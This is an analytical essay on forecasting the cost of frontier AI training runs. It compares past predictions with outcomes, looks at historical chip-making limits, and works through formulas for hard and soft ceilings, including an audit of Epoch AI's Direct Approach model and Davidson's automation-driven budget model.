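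For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. It estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours and priced them at around $2 each. A second method, based on the amortized cost of the chips plus electricity, also gave $490 million. Both methods rely on the same estimate of chip-hours, which comes largely from vague public statements by xAI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

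The next table compares these figures with earlier forecasts. The tournament is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts. About 30 of the superforecasters answered the spending question.

| Forecast for the costliest run | Made in | Estimated outcome | Kind of error |
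|---|---|---|---|
| Trend reaches a $20 billion company limit by about 2022 (Carey) | 2018 | $40 million in 2022 | Growth slowed far below the ceiling |
| $1 billion by 2025 (Cotra) | 2020 | $490 million | Too high by a factor of 2.5, after inflation |
| $35 million by the end of 2024 (superforecaster median) | 2022 | $400 million | Too low by a factor of 11 |
| $60 million by the end of 2024 (expert median) | 2022 | $400 million | Too low by a factor of 7 |
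| $250 million by 2030 (superforecasters' 95th percentile) | 2022 | $400 million in 2024 | Range too narrow |

The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was out of date before the tournament closed. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 at a cost slightly above that median, but did not release the model until March 2023. The superforecasters' 95th percentile is harder to excuse, because they typically gave a 5% chance that the most expensive run would exceed $250 million by 2030, and it probably did so six years early.

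Cotra did much better, though the path she forecast was too high throughout. She thought it quite likely that a run would cost at least $20 million by the end of 2020, but GPT-3, the best-known large model at that point, had cost about $4.6 million. In 2022 she said a billion-dollar run by 2025 had become a little less likely because technology shares had fallen. The outcome for 2025 was between her conservative forecast of $300 million and her central one. She also expected the most expensive run to be unreleased, and perhaps two to eight times larger than anything public. If such a run happened in 2025, her forecast may have been almost exactly right.

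These scores depend on counting only the computing used in the final training run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, about 12 times the cost of the GPT-4.5 run. Epoch AI estimates that the purchase price of the hardware in the most expensive AI supercomputer rose from $200 million in June 2022 to over $7 billion in June 2025. Compared with that hardware price, Cotra's forecast was too low by a factor of about six, and the superforecasters' by a factor in the hundreds. The final run is still the right comparison for Cotra, because that is what she was forecasting.

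### How the low forecasts came about

Hadshar quotes many of the reasons the tournament teams gave for their forecasts. Lower forecasts started from the cost of current projects and applied a modest multiplier. Higher forecasts followed Cotra in assuming fast growth up to an anchor such as company budgets or the cost of past megaprojects.

Several teams thought that costs had been stuck at about $10 million for years. One calculated that the 2018 trend required an experiment costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion in 2021, compared this with GPT-3's $4.6 million, and concluded that costs had flattened. The comparison showed that the fast trend had failed, but it was weak evidence that growth had stopped, since a slower exponential would also have fallen far short of $0.2 billion. The same team cited Carey's calculation that the trend would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, beyond any company's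 budget. That is a good reason to reject the trend, but the ceiling is four orders of magnitude above the cost of current projects, and the calculation gives no reason to expect costs near the bottom of that range.

Other teams expected cheaper computing and better algorithms to offset the growth in model size, so costs would level off or even fall after 2030. This assumes that developers' demand for computing is roughly fixed. In practice, developers spent more as they got more from each dollar.

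Some forecasters thought that limits on the length of a training run might cap its cost, because few people favoured runs of more than a few months. The premise has held up fairly well. Epoch AI finds that runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and expects them to reach the longest worthwhile length, about nine months, around 2027. But a cap on duration limits spending only if something also limits the number of chips. GPT-4.5's training run lasted three to five and a half months and cost ten times the superforecasters' median of $35 million. At $2 per chip-hour, $35 million rents about 6,000 H100s for four months, and OpenAI used at least 40,000.

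Discussion did not correct the error. The experts started with higher forecasts than the superforecasters but lowered them after the two groups exchanged arguments, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. Individually, the reasons for caution were mostly sensible, which may be why people found them persuasive.

Plain extrapolation would have worked better. Epoch AI later estimated that costs grew 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, GPT-4's $40 million would grow to about $550 million three years later, in 2025, which is within 15% of the estimate for Grok 4. Forecasters in 2022 could not have made this calculation, because they did not know about GPT-4. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at the same rate for four years would have given them about $150 million for 2024, which is still too low but about four times as high as $35 million.

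Spending was also one of the easier inputs to forecast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, found that Cotra's growth rates for spending and hardware prices were close to the observed ones. She forecast algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, but the observed rate was 200%. Over five years, that error compounds to a factor of 65, compared with a factor of 2.5 for the error in her spending forecast. Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model.

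### Signs of a slowdown in 2026

If costs grew 2.4-fold for another year after Grok 4, the most expensive training run of 2026 would cost about $1.2 billion. Public estimates do not show such a run yet. *The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, charts data from Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, and the record is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. Developers disclose little, so the data may be missing a larger run, but extrapolated costs of $1.2 billion or more for 2026 may still be too high.

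The best direct evidence comes from Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a fifth of Grok 4's total. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that this figure includes later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. A reply points out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more.

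Money did not limit the size of these runs. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $100 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023 (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). The run would take about 0.25% of a year's spending at that quarterly rate, and a run ten times larger would take 2.5%.

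Developers seem to have found better uses for the computing power. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, who attributes the pause in scaling up pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) to the returns available from training models to reason. He expected the pause to end once the returns from the two were similar. The article also describes heavy spending on experiments to find more efficient training methods. If this explanation is right, the largest training run could start growing again quickly, because developers already have the money and chips.

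In both 2018 and 2026, the largest training run cost far less than developers could pay. A ceiling on willingness to spend does not account for the chance that growth slows for ordinary commercial reasons, so forecasters need to judge separately how likely that is.

### Predicted limits in chip making

Chip making has a much longer record, including limits that engineers derived from physics with some care. In *Fundamental limitations in microelectronics* (1972), Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead calculated how small a transistor could get before its insulating layer broke down or current leaked through it. They concluded that a chip could hold 10 to 100 million transistors per square centimetre. In the late 1970s, many engineers expected optical lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns, to stop working at features of about one micrometre. The table compares these predictions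 with later chips.

| Prediction | Date | Outcome | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10⁷ to 10⁸ transistors per square centimetre | 1972 | About 10¹⁰ in Nvidia's H100 (2022) | Limit passed by a factor of 100 to 1,000 |
| Optical lithography stops near 1 micrometre | Late 1970s | Lines about 26 nanometres wide by 2014 | Limit passed by a factor of about 40 |
| Lasers of 193 nanometres cannot print much below 69 nanometres | 2000s | The same 26-nanometre lines | Limit passed by a factor of 2.7 |
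| Clock speeds of about 29 gigahertz by 2016 | 2001 | 4 to 5 gigahertz | Forecast too high by a factor of about 6 |

The line widths come from Intel's "14-nanometre" process, in which the closest metal lines repeated every 52 nanometres. The names of chip generations stopped matching physical dimensions long ago, and taking this one literally would make it look as if the industry had beaten the 193-nanometre limit by a factor of five.

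The economist Rebecca Henderson studied the lithography predictions in *Of life cycles real and imaginary* (1995). The forecasters had calculated the limits of the equipment they knew. She found that optical lithography outlived those limits because of improvements they had not anticipated in components such as lenses, in related technologies, and in what users could do with the machines.

Lithography with 193-nanometre light eventually became impractical for the finest patterns, and chipmakers began using extreme-ultraviolet machines in volume around 2019. The limit was real, but it did not limit the density of chips, because a replacement was ready. The replacement arrived more than a decade later than the industry had planned, and engineers had also underestimated what the old method could do.

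By contrast, growth in clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, slowed sharply after a warning about heat. Intel's fastest desktop chips went from 66 megahertz in 1993 to 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, a rise of about 40% a year. The industry's 2001 roadmap projected that speeds would keep rising, to about 29 gigahertz in 2016. That year, Intel's Pat Gelsinger warned that on current trends the heat from each square centimetre of a processor would match that of a nuclear reactor within a few years. Intel cancelled its planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004, and its fastest desktop chips reached only 6 gigahertz in 2023, a rise of 2.5% a year from 2004.

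The heat that a circuit gives off in switching is roughly proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency.

For decades, each generation of smaller transistors ran at a lower voltage, so designers could raise the frequency without producing more heat per square centimetre. By about 2005, they could not lower the voltage much further without too much current leakage, so raising the frequency produced more heat.

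Even the ceiling on clock speed is partly economic. Enthusiasts have run desktop processors at over 9 gigahertz by cooling them with liquid helium, but hardly anyone would pay for that in ordinary use. Designers instead put many processing units on each chip and ran them in parallel. An H100 runs at 1.83 gigahertz, half the speed of the fastest Pentium 4, but performs tens of thousands of times as many operations per second. A forecaster who correctly predicted the clock speed limit in 2001 and used it to cap a chip's computing power would have been far less accurate than one who ignored the limit.

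### Which kinds of ceiling moved

The limits that rest on physical law alone have not moved. Light still obeys the law of diffraction, and no one has erased a bit with less energy than the Landauer limit allows. But this is weak evidence that such ceilings are useful, because ordinary chips use hundreds of millions of times the Landauer energy for each operation and so have never tested that limit.

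Limits that depend on a particular technology have moved by factors of roughly 3 to 1,000. The size of the error seems to depend on how much the calculation assumed would stay fixed, and for how long. The 69-nanometre limit assumed one light source and one way of designing the stencil, and engineers got past it by less than a factor of three. Materials, voltages and the shape of the transistor all changed in the 50 years after Hoeneisen and Mead calculated their limit. This suggests giving a technology-based ceiling a wider range for 2060 than for 2035, with most of the extra width on the upper side.

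Limits based on willingness to pay are harder to judge because no training run has come close enough to test them, but total spending gives some indication. Carey's company limit came from research budgets of about $20 billion a year, while Amazon alone expected to invest $220 billion in 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because most of Amazon's investment goes into buildings and equipment that will serve customers. Still, within eight years, large companies have proved willing to commit about ten times as much money as that limit assumed. They committed it because they expected to earn it back from AI, and spending could fall just as quickly if those expectations do.

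A range from one-tenth of the central estimate to ten times it would cover most of these errors, but it would miss the 1972 density limit and narrowly miss the superforecasters' median. Epoch AI's 80% interval for willingness to spend is about that wide, and nothing in the record justifies narrowing it. A forecaster who sets a single value, as Cotra did with 1% of national output, should at least try values ten times higher and lower.

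### Why broken ceilings are easier to remember

Lists of predicted limits that proved wrong tend to make every ceiling look temporary. People retell the story of optical lithography because confident experts were wrong about an industry that later became very successful. When a limit holds, growth stops, people turn to other things, and few look up who predicted it. Airliners have cruised at about the same speed since the 1960s, but people rarely mention this when discussing technological limits.

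Suppose writers are five times as likely to mention a ceiling that broke as one that held. If four out of five ceilings on a list were broken, the broken ones would make up only

(4/5) / (4/5 + 1) ≈ 44%

of all the ceilings that growth had tested. The factor of five is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. Ceilings that growth never reached, such as Carey's, complicate the count further. They have not been broken, but it would be misleading to score them as successes.

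Recording forecasts in advance avoids much of this problem, because nobody can drop the forgettable ones afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

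These were forecasts of outcomes, not ceilings, so they are only indirect evidence about ceilings. They are evidence against a general rule that experts underestimate technology, because the same people underestimated one field and overestimated another, carbon capture, by a factor of more than 30.

Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no evidence that even the median beat the trend rule. These results support extrapolating a trend without adjustment in the near term unless a ceiling is close, since the questions covered only a few years and many concerned quantities that change slowly. They provide little evidence about the 2040s, when most of the ceilings on AI inputs would start to matter under slower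 growth.

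## Choosing between a hard and a soft ceiling

After setting a ceiling, a forecaster has to decide whether to discard the simulated futures that would exceed it, hold them at the ceiling, or slow their growth as they approach it. This choice can change the median forecast by more than a factor of three, even when the ceiling stays the same.

### Four formulas

Let v be the value that the trend would reach in some year without a ceiling, and let L be the ceiling. Clipping replaces v with

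min(v, L).

Growth runs at full speed until it reaches the ceiling and then stops.

Truncation works on the whole distribution of v at once. If f(v) is the probability density and F(L) is the probability that v falls below the ceiling, the new density is

f(v) / F(L) below the ceiling, and zero above it.

This implies that futures with growth fast enough to pass the ceiling were never possible, so the probability assigned to those futures moves to the slower ones.

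The logistic curve is a soft ceiling. For a trend that starts far below L, it gives very nearly

v / (1 + v/L),

the same formula that GATE uses for the Earth's heat limit. Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model uses an exponential soft ceiling:

L × (1 − e^(−v/L)).

Either soft ceiling slows growth more and more as the trend approaches the limit. The table shows what fraction of the ceiling the forecast reaches under each formula.

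| Trend as a multiple of the ceiling | Clipping | Exponential soft ceiling | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 39% | 33% |
| 1 | 100% | 63% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 86% | 67% |
| 10 | 100% | 99.995% | 91% |

If spending grows by 62.7% a year, the clipped trend reaches 90% of the ceiling about two years before the exponential version and nearly five years before the logistic one. If spending grows 3.5-fold a year, the gaps shrink to nine months and just under two years.

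These differences are small compared with the usual uncertainty about where to set the ceiling. *Transformative AI and Compute* reports that Cotra limited algorithmic progress to between one and five orders of magnitude, with compute requirements halving every two to three years. At 2.5 years per halving, those two limits are 33 years of progress apart. Switching from clipping to a logistic curve changes the result by at most a factor of two, or 2.5 years of progress.

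The choice between a soft and a hard ceiling matters much more if the soft ceiling's formula works on orders of magnitude, as GATE's rule for hardware efficiency does, because growth then starts to slow long before the limit is near. With the central limit for conventional chips, 207 times the H100's efficiency, and a doubling time of 2.7 years, a trend with a hard ceiling reaches the limit after 21 years. By then, the exponential soft ceiling would allow a 131-fold improvement, while GATE's rule would allow only a 29-fold improvement.

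### A worked example

Suppose the base-10 logarithm of spending in some future year follows a normal distribution with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 1, so median spending is $1 trillion. If the ceiling is $316 billion (a logarithm of 11.5), the trend exceeds it in 69% of draws.

| Treatment | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | $52 billion | $1.0 trillion | $19 trillion |
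| Clipping | $52 billion | $316 billion | $316 billion |
| Exponential soft ceiling | $48 billion | $303 billion | $316 billion |
| Logistic curve | $45 billion | $240 billion | $311 billion |
| Truncation | $14 billion | $96 billion | $257 billion |

Clipping puts 69% of the probability on the ceiling, so the median is 11.5. Truncation keeps only the lowest 31% of the original distribution and rescales it to total 100%. The new median is the original 15th percentile, about 10.98, which is a factor of 3.3 below the clipped median.

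Truncation lowers the median even when the ceiling is well above it. With a ceiling of $10 trillion, clipping leaves the median at $1 trillion, but truncation cuts it to about $630 billion.

Trends over time have a worse problem, because the result depends on how far into the future the model runs. Suppose a forecaster uses the growth rates in the appendix to Epoch AI's model, starts from $60 million in 2022, and discards every path that passes a fixed ceiling of $165 billion before the model's final year.

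| Final year of the model | Paths that survive | Median spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 100% | $2.9 billion |
| 2042 | 26% | $0.8 billion |
| 2060 | 4% | $0.2 billion |
| 2100 | 0.8% | $0.1 billion |

Almost any steady growth passes the ceiling eventually, so a model that runs to 2100 and discards every path that crosses the ceiling keeps only those with very slow growth. This lowers its 2030 forecast by a factor of nearly 30, even though the ceiling is far from binding in 2030. Truncating each year's distribution separately avoids this problem, but it allows a growth rate in the 2030 forecast and rules out the same rate in the 2042 forecast.

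Truncation makes sense for values that are impossible or that the evidence rules out. Epoch AI uses it for growth rates, for example to exclude futures in which world output shrinks by more than 1% a year indefinitely. Truncation is a poor way to represent a budget limit, because a company that will run out of money in 2042 can still spend freely in 2030.

### Clipping at a physical limit

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* uses clipping to forecast the performance of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that most developers use for training. In data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, transistor size and the number of cores (the units that calculate in parallel) explained almost all the differences in speed. The model extends the trend in each feature until that feature reaches a limit.

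Nobody knows these limits exactly, so the model draws them at random 1,000 times. In most draws, the smallest possible transistor is between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still fit more cores on a chip by using fewer transistors for each, down to a minimum, which the model also draws at random. The lowest figure in the data was 600,000 transistors per core.

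Each simulated path therefore has two sharp corners. At the median, transistors stop shrinking in about 2030 and designers run out of ways to add cores in about 2033. The final speed is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The corners fall in different years on different paths, so the median across all paths bends gradually even though every ceiling in the model is hard.

When Epoch AI ran the model for the median GPU, the projected final speed was 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, higher than for the fastest GPUs, even though both should end at the same physical limit. The median GPU had been improving faster, and the model extended that difference up to the limit. Epoch AI places more trust in the projection for the fastest GPUs.

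The 10¹⁵ figure is for 32-bit arithmetic without the specialized circuits that AI training relies on, so anyone using it as a ceiling needs to check that it matches the arithmetic they are forecasting. An H100 already performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with those circuits and 16-bit numbers.

Epoch AI also converts the limit to 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, assuming that each chip lasts three years. But a chip running at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for three years performs about 10²² to 10²³ FLOP in total, so the conversion seems to have left out the chip's price. At $5,000 a chip, the price Epoch AI assumed in its 2023 model, the limit is about 2 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, leaving out this factor of 5,000 delays the projected date of reaching the ceiling by about 31 years.

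### Epoch AI's 2023 model in full

Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model combines several kinds of ceiling. It also estimates the compute requirement, T, in an unusual way. It starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's errors from its size and the amount of training data. It then uses the predicted errors to calculate how much text an ideal judge would have to read to tell the AI's writing from a human's.

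Human judges are slower than an ideal judge, so the model multiplies this amount by a slowdown factor with a median of 53. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* gives a chess example. If an ideal judge needs 25 moves to spot the AI and the slowdown factor is 10, a human judge needs 250. Most games end within 100 moves, so in practice the AI passes for a grandmaster. In Epoch AI's test, the AI has to pass for a human in scientific writing over roughly the length of a scientific paper, which has an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

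Epoch AI then adjusts T in two ways. First, it lowers the probability of small values, much like a gentle truncation from below. This is appropriate because training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI, which is evidence about T. Second, it accounts for the scaling-law method giving an upper bound, since there may be ways to automate science that need less compute than imitating scientists. It multiplies each value's distance from 10²⁵, in orders of magnitude, by five-sevenths, so a requirement of 10³² FLOP becomes 10³⁰.

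The other side of the inequality, A × I × F, contains four ceilings.

| Quantity | Ceiling | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on one training run (I) | Median 0.14% of world output, 80% interval 0.0137% to 1.46% | Exponential soft ceiling |
| Algorithmic progress (A) | Median 5.2 orders of magnitude, 80% interval 2.2 to 12 | Exponential soft ceiling |
| Gains from specializing hardware for AI (part of F) | 250-fold | Clipping |
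| Speed of the underlying GPUs (part of F) | Apparently the plateau in *Predicting GPU Performance* | Clipping |

In each simulated future, the model draws the ceilings and growth rates once and then steps forward a year at a time. For spending, it keeps track of an unlimited trend, S, which grows at the same rate forever. Each year it passes S through the soft ceiling to get actual spending:

I = L × (1 − e^(−S/L)), where L is the drawn share of that year's world output.

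When S equals L, the developer spends 63% of the ceiling. Later on, spending grows only as fast as the world economy.

S never slows down, even in years when the ceiling limits spending. By 2050 the median trend is around $50 trillion, over a hundred times the median ceiling. If a user raised the ceiling tenfold in that year, spending in the model would jump tenfold at once. A logistic curve that the modeller updates from actual spending would take at least five years to rise that much at 62.7% growth. The logistic version is therefore more realistic for a model in which ceilings can change over time.

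### Old values and misprints

Epoch AI revised the model several times, and parts of the published description date from different versions. In the main text, spending grows by 146% to 246% a year, or roughly threefold. The appendix still has the earlier range of 34% to 91%, which was based on the largest training runs. Epoch AI replaced that range in October 2023 because it decided that the trend across all significant runs was a better guide.

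The trend reaches the median ceiling in about 2039 at the appendix's central rate, but in about 2029 at the main text's. The newer range is closer to the 2.4- to 3.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI has measured since.

The appendix's rate of algorithmic progress is older still. It matches the result of a staff poll that Epoch AI stopped using in July 2023, so a reader who rebuilds the model from the appendix gets a mixture of versions. Hadshar ran into this problem in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which lists the default rate of algorithmic progress as 0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year in one table and 0.35 to 0.75 in another, though both tables give the same median arrival date of 2036.

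Convergence Analysis reports a median of 2033, and Epoch AI's final version gives 2029. Several inputs changed between these versions, so the difference does not measure the effect of any one of them.

The formula for hardware contains what looks like a misprint. If h is the yearly gain from specialization in orders of magnitude, the printed formula multiplies GPU speed by

10^max((t − 2022) × h, log₁₀ 250).

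A ceiling requires taking the minimum of these two quantities. Taking the maximum would give chips the whole 250-fold gain immediately, and after about 24 years at the median rate, the gain would pass 250 and keep growing without limit.

Epoch AI's other figures support the minimum. Epoch AI says the model gives 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2023. For a $5,000 chip that lasts two or three years, this implies 2 to 4 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, which is reasonable for a top GPU of that time in 32-bit arithmetic. An extra factor of 250 would raise price-performance to about 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar.

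A similar slip affects the estimate of how long chips stay in use. In a footnote, Epoch AI gives the lifetime in years as 1.2 / (r + 0.1), where r is the yearly growth in chip speed. This gives three years if speeds grow by 30% a year, and 12 years once they stop growing. The appendix replaces r with the ratio of one year's speed to the previous year's, which is 1.3 instead of 0.3 for 30% growth. The lifetimes are then about 10 months with 30% growth and 13 months with none.

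Under the footnote's formula, price-performance keeps rising after chip speed reaches its ceiling, because owners no longer have a reason to replace their chips and so use them for longer. The longer lifetime alone raises price-performance by a factor of four. A forecaster who put the ceiling directly on price-performance would have to include this gain.

*Predicting GPU Performance* also takes a maximum in its printed formulas for both features. That is correct for transistor size, which falls towards its limit, but wrong for the number of cores, which rises. Judging by the published figures, all of these errors seem to be in the write-up and not in the simulation. Epoch AI released the code, which is a better guide than the printed formulas for anyone reusing the model.

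### When the ceiling is uncertain

The model's spending ceiling has a lognormal distribution. The median is about $165 billion in 2023, but the mean is $860 billion because a few draws are enormous. In about one draw in a hundred, the ceiling would allow a single training run to cost more than 10% of world output. Truncation is a good remedy here because such draws represent mistaken beliefs about the ceiling, rather than futures that develop normally until they reach it. A forecaster who decides that no developer would ever spend more than, say, 5% of world output can remove the draws above that level.

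Uncertainty about the ceiling also changes when it starts to bind. With the appendix's growth rates, and the world economy growing at its central rate, by 2034 the trend has passed a ceiling fixed at the median in about 5% of draws. If the ceiling varies as well, the figure is 16%, because some draws have very low ceilings. By 2050 the trend has passed the fixed ceiling slightly more often, in 88% of draws compared with 86% for the uncertain one. A forecaster who uses a single central value will therefore underestimate the ceiling's effect on forecasts for early dates.

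Averaging over uncertain ceilings also softens the forecast. Suppose the trend in some year equals the median ceiling. If the ceiling is as uncertain as Epoch AI assumes and the forecaster clips the trend at the ceiling in every draw, the geometric mean of spending is 48% of the median ceiling, lower than the 63% that the exponential formula gives for a known ceiling. The record of past ceilings supports a wide range, and with a range this wide, most of the softness in the average comes from uncertainty about the ceiling's level.

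### Combining several ceilings

The combined ceiling in each draw is the lowest of the separate ceilings, including the power ceiling. Its median is therefore at or below the lowest of the separate medians.

The table applies this to the 80% intervals for 2030 in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, which cover four ceilings: chips, data, communication delays and power across many US sites. Each ceiling is treated as lognormal.

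| Ceilings combined | Relationship | Median ceiling for 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power alone | | 2.0 × 10²⁹ |
| Power and chips | Perfectly correlated | 2.0 × 10²⁹ |
| Power and chips | Correlation of 0.5 | 1.7 × 10²⁹ |
| Power and chips | Independent | 1.4 × 10²⁹ |
| All four | Independent | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |

The data ceiling lowers the result even though its central estimate is 17 times higher than that of the power ceiling. Its range is so wide that it is the lowest of the four ceilings in about one draw in six. A forecaster who looked only at central estimates would have dismissed it.

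Ceilings that share a cause should rise and fall together. A greater willingness to spend, for example, raises the spending ceiling and eventually the supply of chips and power. Treating such ceilings as independent overstates the chance that at least one is low, and the error grows with the number of ceilings. If four independent ceilings have the same median and each has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the median of the lowest is ten times lower than the median of any one of them. A forecaster could therefore lower the overall ceiling tenfold just by splitting one constraint into four and drawing each independently.

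Epoch AI uses a Gaussian copula to correlate its inputs. The program draws a set of correlated, normally distributed numbers, converts each one to a percentile, and takes the value at that percentile of the corresponding input's distribution. This lets a forecaster choose the shape of each distribution and the correlations separately.

Epoch AI assumes a correlation of +0.5 between the length of training runs and growth in power capacity, on the grounds that developers short of power will train for longer. That reasoning implies a negative correlation. Its correlation between run length and chip production has the same problem, while the one between run length and chip efficiency has the expected negative sign.

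The sign of the correlation between power and run length affects the width of the range because FLOP is proportional to power multiplied by time. If the 80% intervals are 2 to 45 gigawatts for power and two to nine months for run length, the 80% interval for their product spans a factor of about 60 when the correlation is +0.5 and about 15 when it is −0.5. Epoch AI's range for power may therefore be somewhat too wide.

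A developer who can train either at one large site or across many smaller ones will choose whichever allows the larger run, so the higher of the two limits applies. Epoch AI first takes the lower of the limits that power and bandwidth place on a network of sites, because the network needs both. It then takes the higher of that result and the limit for a single site. Taking the lowest value throughout could let a shortage of bandwidth between sites restrict a run that uses only one site.

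It is also easy to apply soft ceilings twice. If a forecaster applies the exponential formula to a trend and then applies it again to the result with an equal ceiling, the final value can never exceed 63% of that ceiling. It is better to find the lowest ceiling in each draw first, then apply the soft formula once.

### Which form suits which limit

Clipping suits a physical limit best, because no amount of money or effort can get past it. The forecaster should draw the limit from a distribution, as the GPU model does, since its exact level is usually uncertain. To forecast when hardware will approach the limit, GATE's rule is worth trying instead of clipping, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Even a hard limit may apply to only one kind of computer, as the CMOS estimate by Ho and colleagues does.

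Supply ceilings rise every year as companies build more capacity, so a limit on yearly growth represents them better than a fixed level:

next year's supply ≤ g × this year's supply.

Energy modellers use the same method. TIMES-NZ's *Capital expenditure constraints* explains that a model of New Zealand's energy system will often replace all existing lighting with LEDs as soon as they are the cheapest option. Such a sudden switch is not always realistic, so the modellers limit how fast some technologies can spread. If AI developers wanted ten times the current supply of chips and g were 2.5, they would have to wait two and a half years.

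The value of g isn't fixed. A limit based on the growth in chip sales since 2024, about 2.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, would have ruled out the surge of 2023.

Forecasters may also have reason to lower g as projects get larger, since larger projects can take longer to build. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion cluster, which will need over 1.5 gigawatts, to take four to five years, far longer than xAI's 300-megawatt Colossus. A falling g produces a soft ceiling with an identifiable cause, and forecasters can check it against construction schedules.

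For spending, the exponential soft ceiling is a sensible default. A company that borrows more and more for one project usually has to pay higher interest and persuade investors who are more doubtful, so its spending should slow before it stops. A government programme with a fixed appropriation is closer to clipping. Epoch AI's range for the spending ceiling spans a factor of a hundred, while the exponential formula and clipping never differ by more than a factor of 1.6, so a forecaster with limited time would do better to work on estimating the ceiling's level than on choosing between the two formulas.

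## Deciding whether AI progress would raise or bypass the ceiling

Clipping, truncation and soft ceilings all start from a limit that the forecaster supplies. A ceiling is fixed if nothing AI does in the model can change it, even if it rises each year with ordinary economic growth. A responsive ceiling depends on how capable AI has become. It might rise because AI has made the world richer, or because investors have seen what AI can do and want to pay for more.

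AI progress could also leave the ceiling in place but make it matter less. Money, chips and energy limit I × F, the physical FLOP in a training run. Better algorithms raise A, so effective compute can still increase after physical compute stops growing.

The best argument for a fixed ceiling is that a richer economy can raise it only after AI has changed the economy, and a forecast of transformative AI ends at about that point. But the ceiling could rise sooner, because AI could do a great deal of valuable work well before it becomes transformative, and investors could act before seeing the results.

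### A budget that grows with automation

The best-known model with a responsive budget comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. It builds on Cotra's approach but lets AI speed up its own development. At each step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and the share of the world's cognitive tasks that AI could then automate. That share determines how fast hardware and software improve and world output grows, and therefore how large the next run can be. In the central case, automating 20% of tasks takes 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and automating all of them takes 10³⁶.

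Investors respond once AI could readily automate 6% of tasks, weighted by economic value. World spending on AI computing then doubles about every three years, and the largest run takes a rapidly growing share of it. (The report describes the share as growing about threefold a year, but its own growth rates imply twofold.) The cost of a single run can rise until it reaches about 1% of world output. Davidson based the three-year doubling on recent chip sales, the time needed to build a chip factory, and the growth of munitions production in wartime.

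Automation raises world output, and the cap rises with it. If AI performs a fraction x of all tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). Output can rise further if AI does its own tasks in enormous quantities, but the remaining human tasks limit the gain. Under Davidson's best guess about the strength of this bottleneck, output grows by at most a factor of 1/(1 − x)³.

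The next table applies these formulas to a ceiling set as a share of world output. The last column shows how long the cost of the largest run would take to reach the ceiling if it grew 3.5-fold a year (the shorter times) or 2.4-fold a year (the longer times).

| Change | Ceiling multiplies by | Extra years of growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates 20% of tasks | 1.25 to 2 | 0.2–0.8 |
| AI automates 50% of tasks | 2 to 8 | 0.6–2.4 |
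| AI automates 75% of tasks | 4 to 64 | 1.1–4.8 |
| The share rises from 0.14% to 1.46%, with no automation | 10 | 1.9–2.7 |

The last row changes willingness to spend from the median to the upper end of Epoch AI's range. That change affects the ceiling more than automating half of the world's tasks would.

With the same distribution of compute requirements, Davidson's median date is 2043, ten years before Cotra's. Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to AI speeding up research and economic growth, and about two to the largest run taking a bigger share of output sooner. The 1% cap has little effect because, in most simulations, AI can do all cognitive work before any run costs that much.

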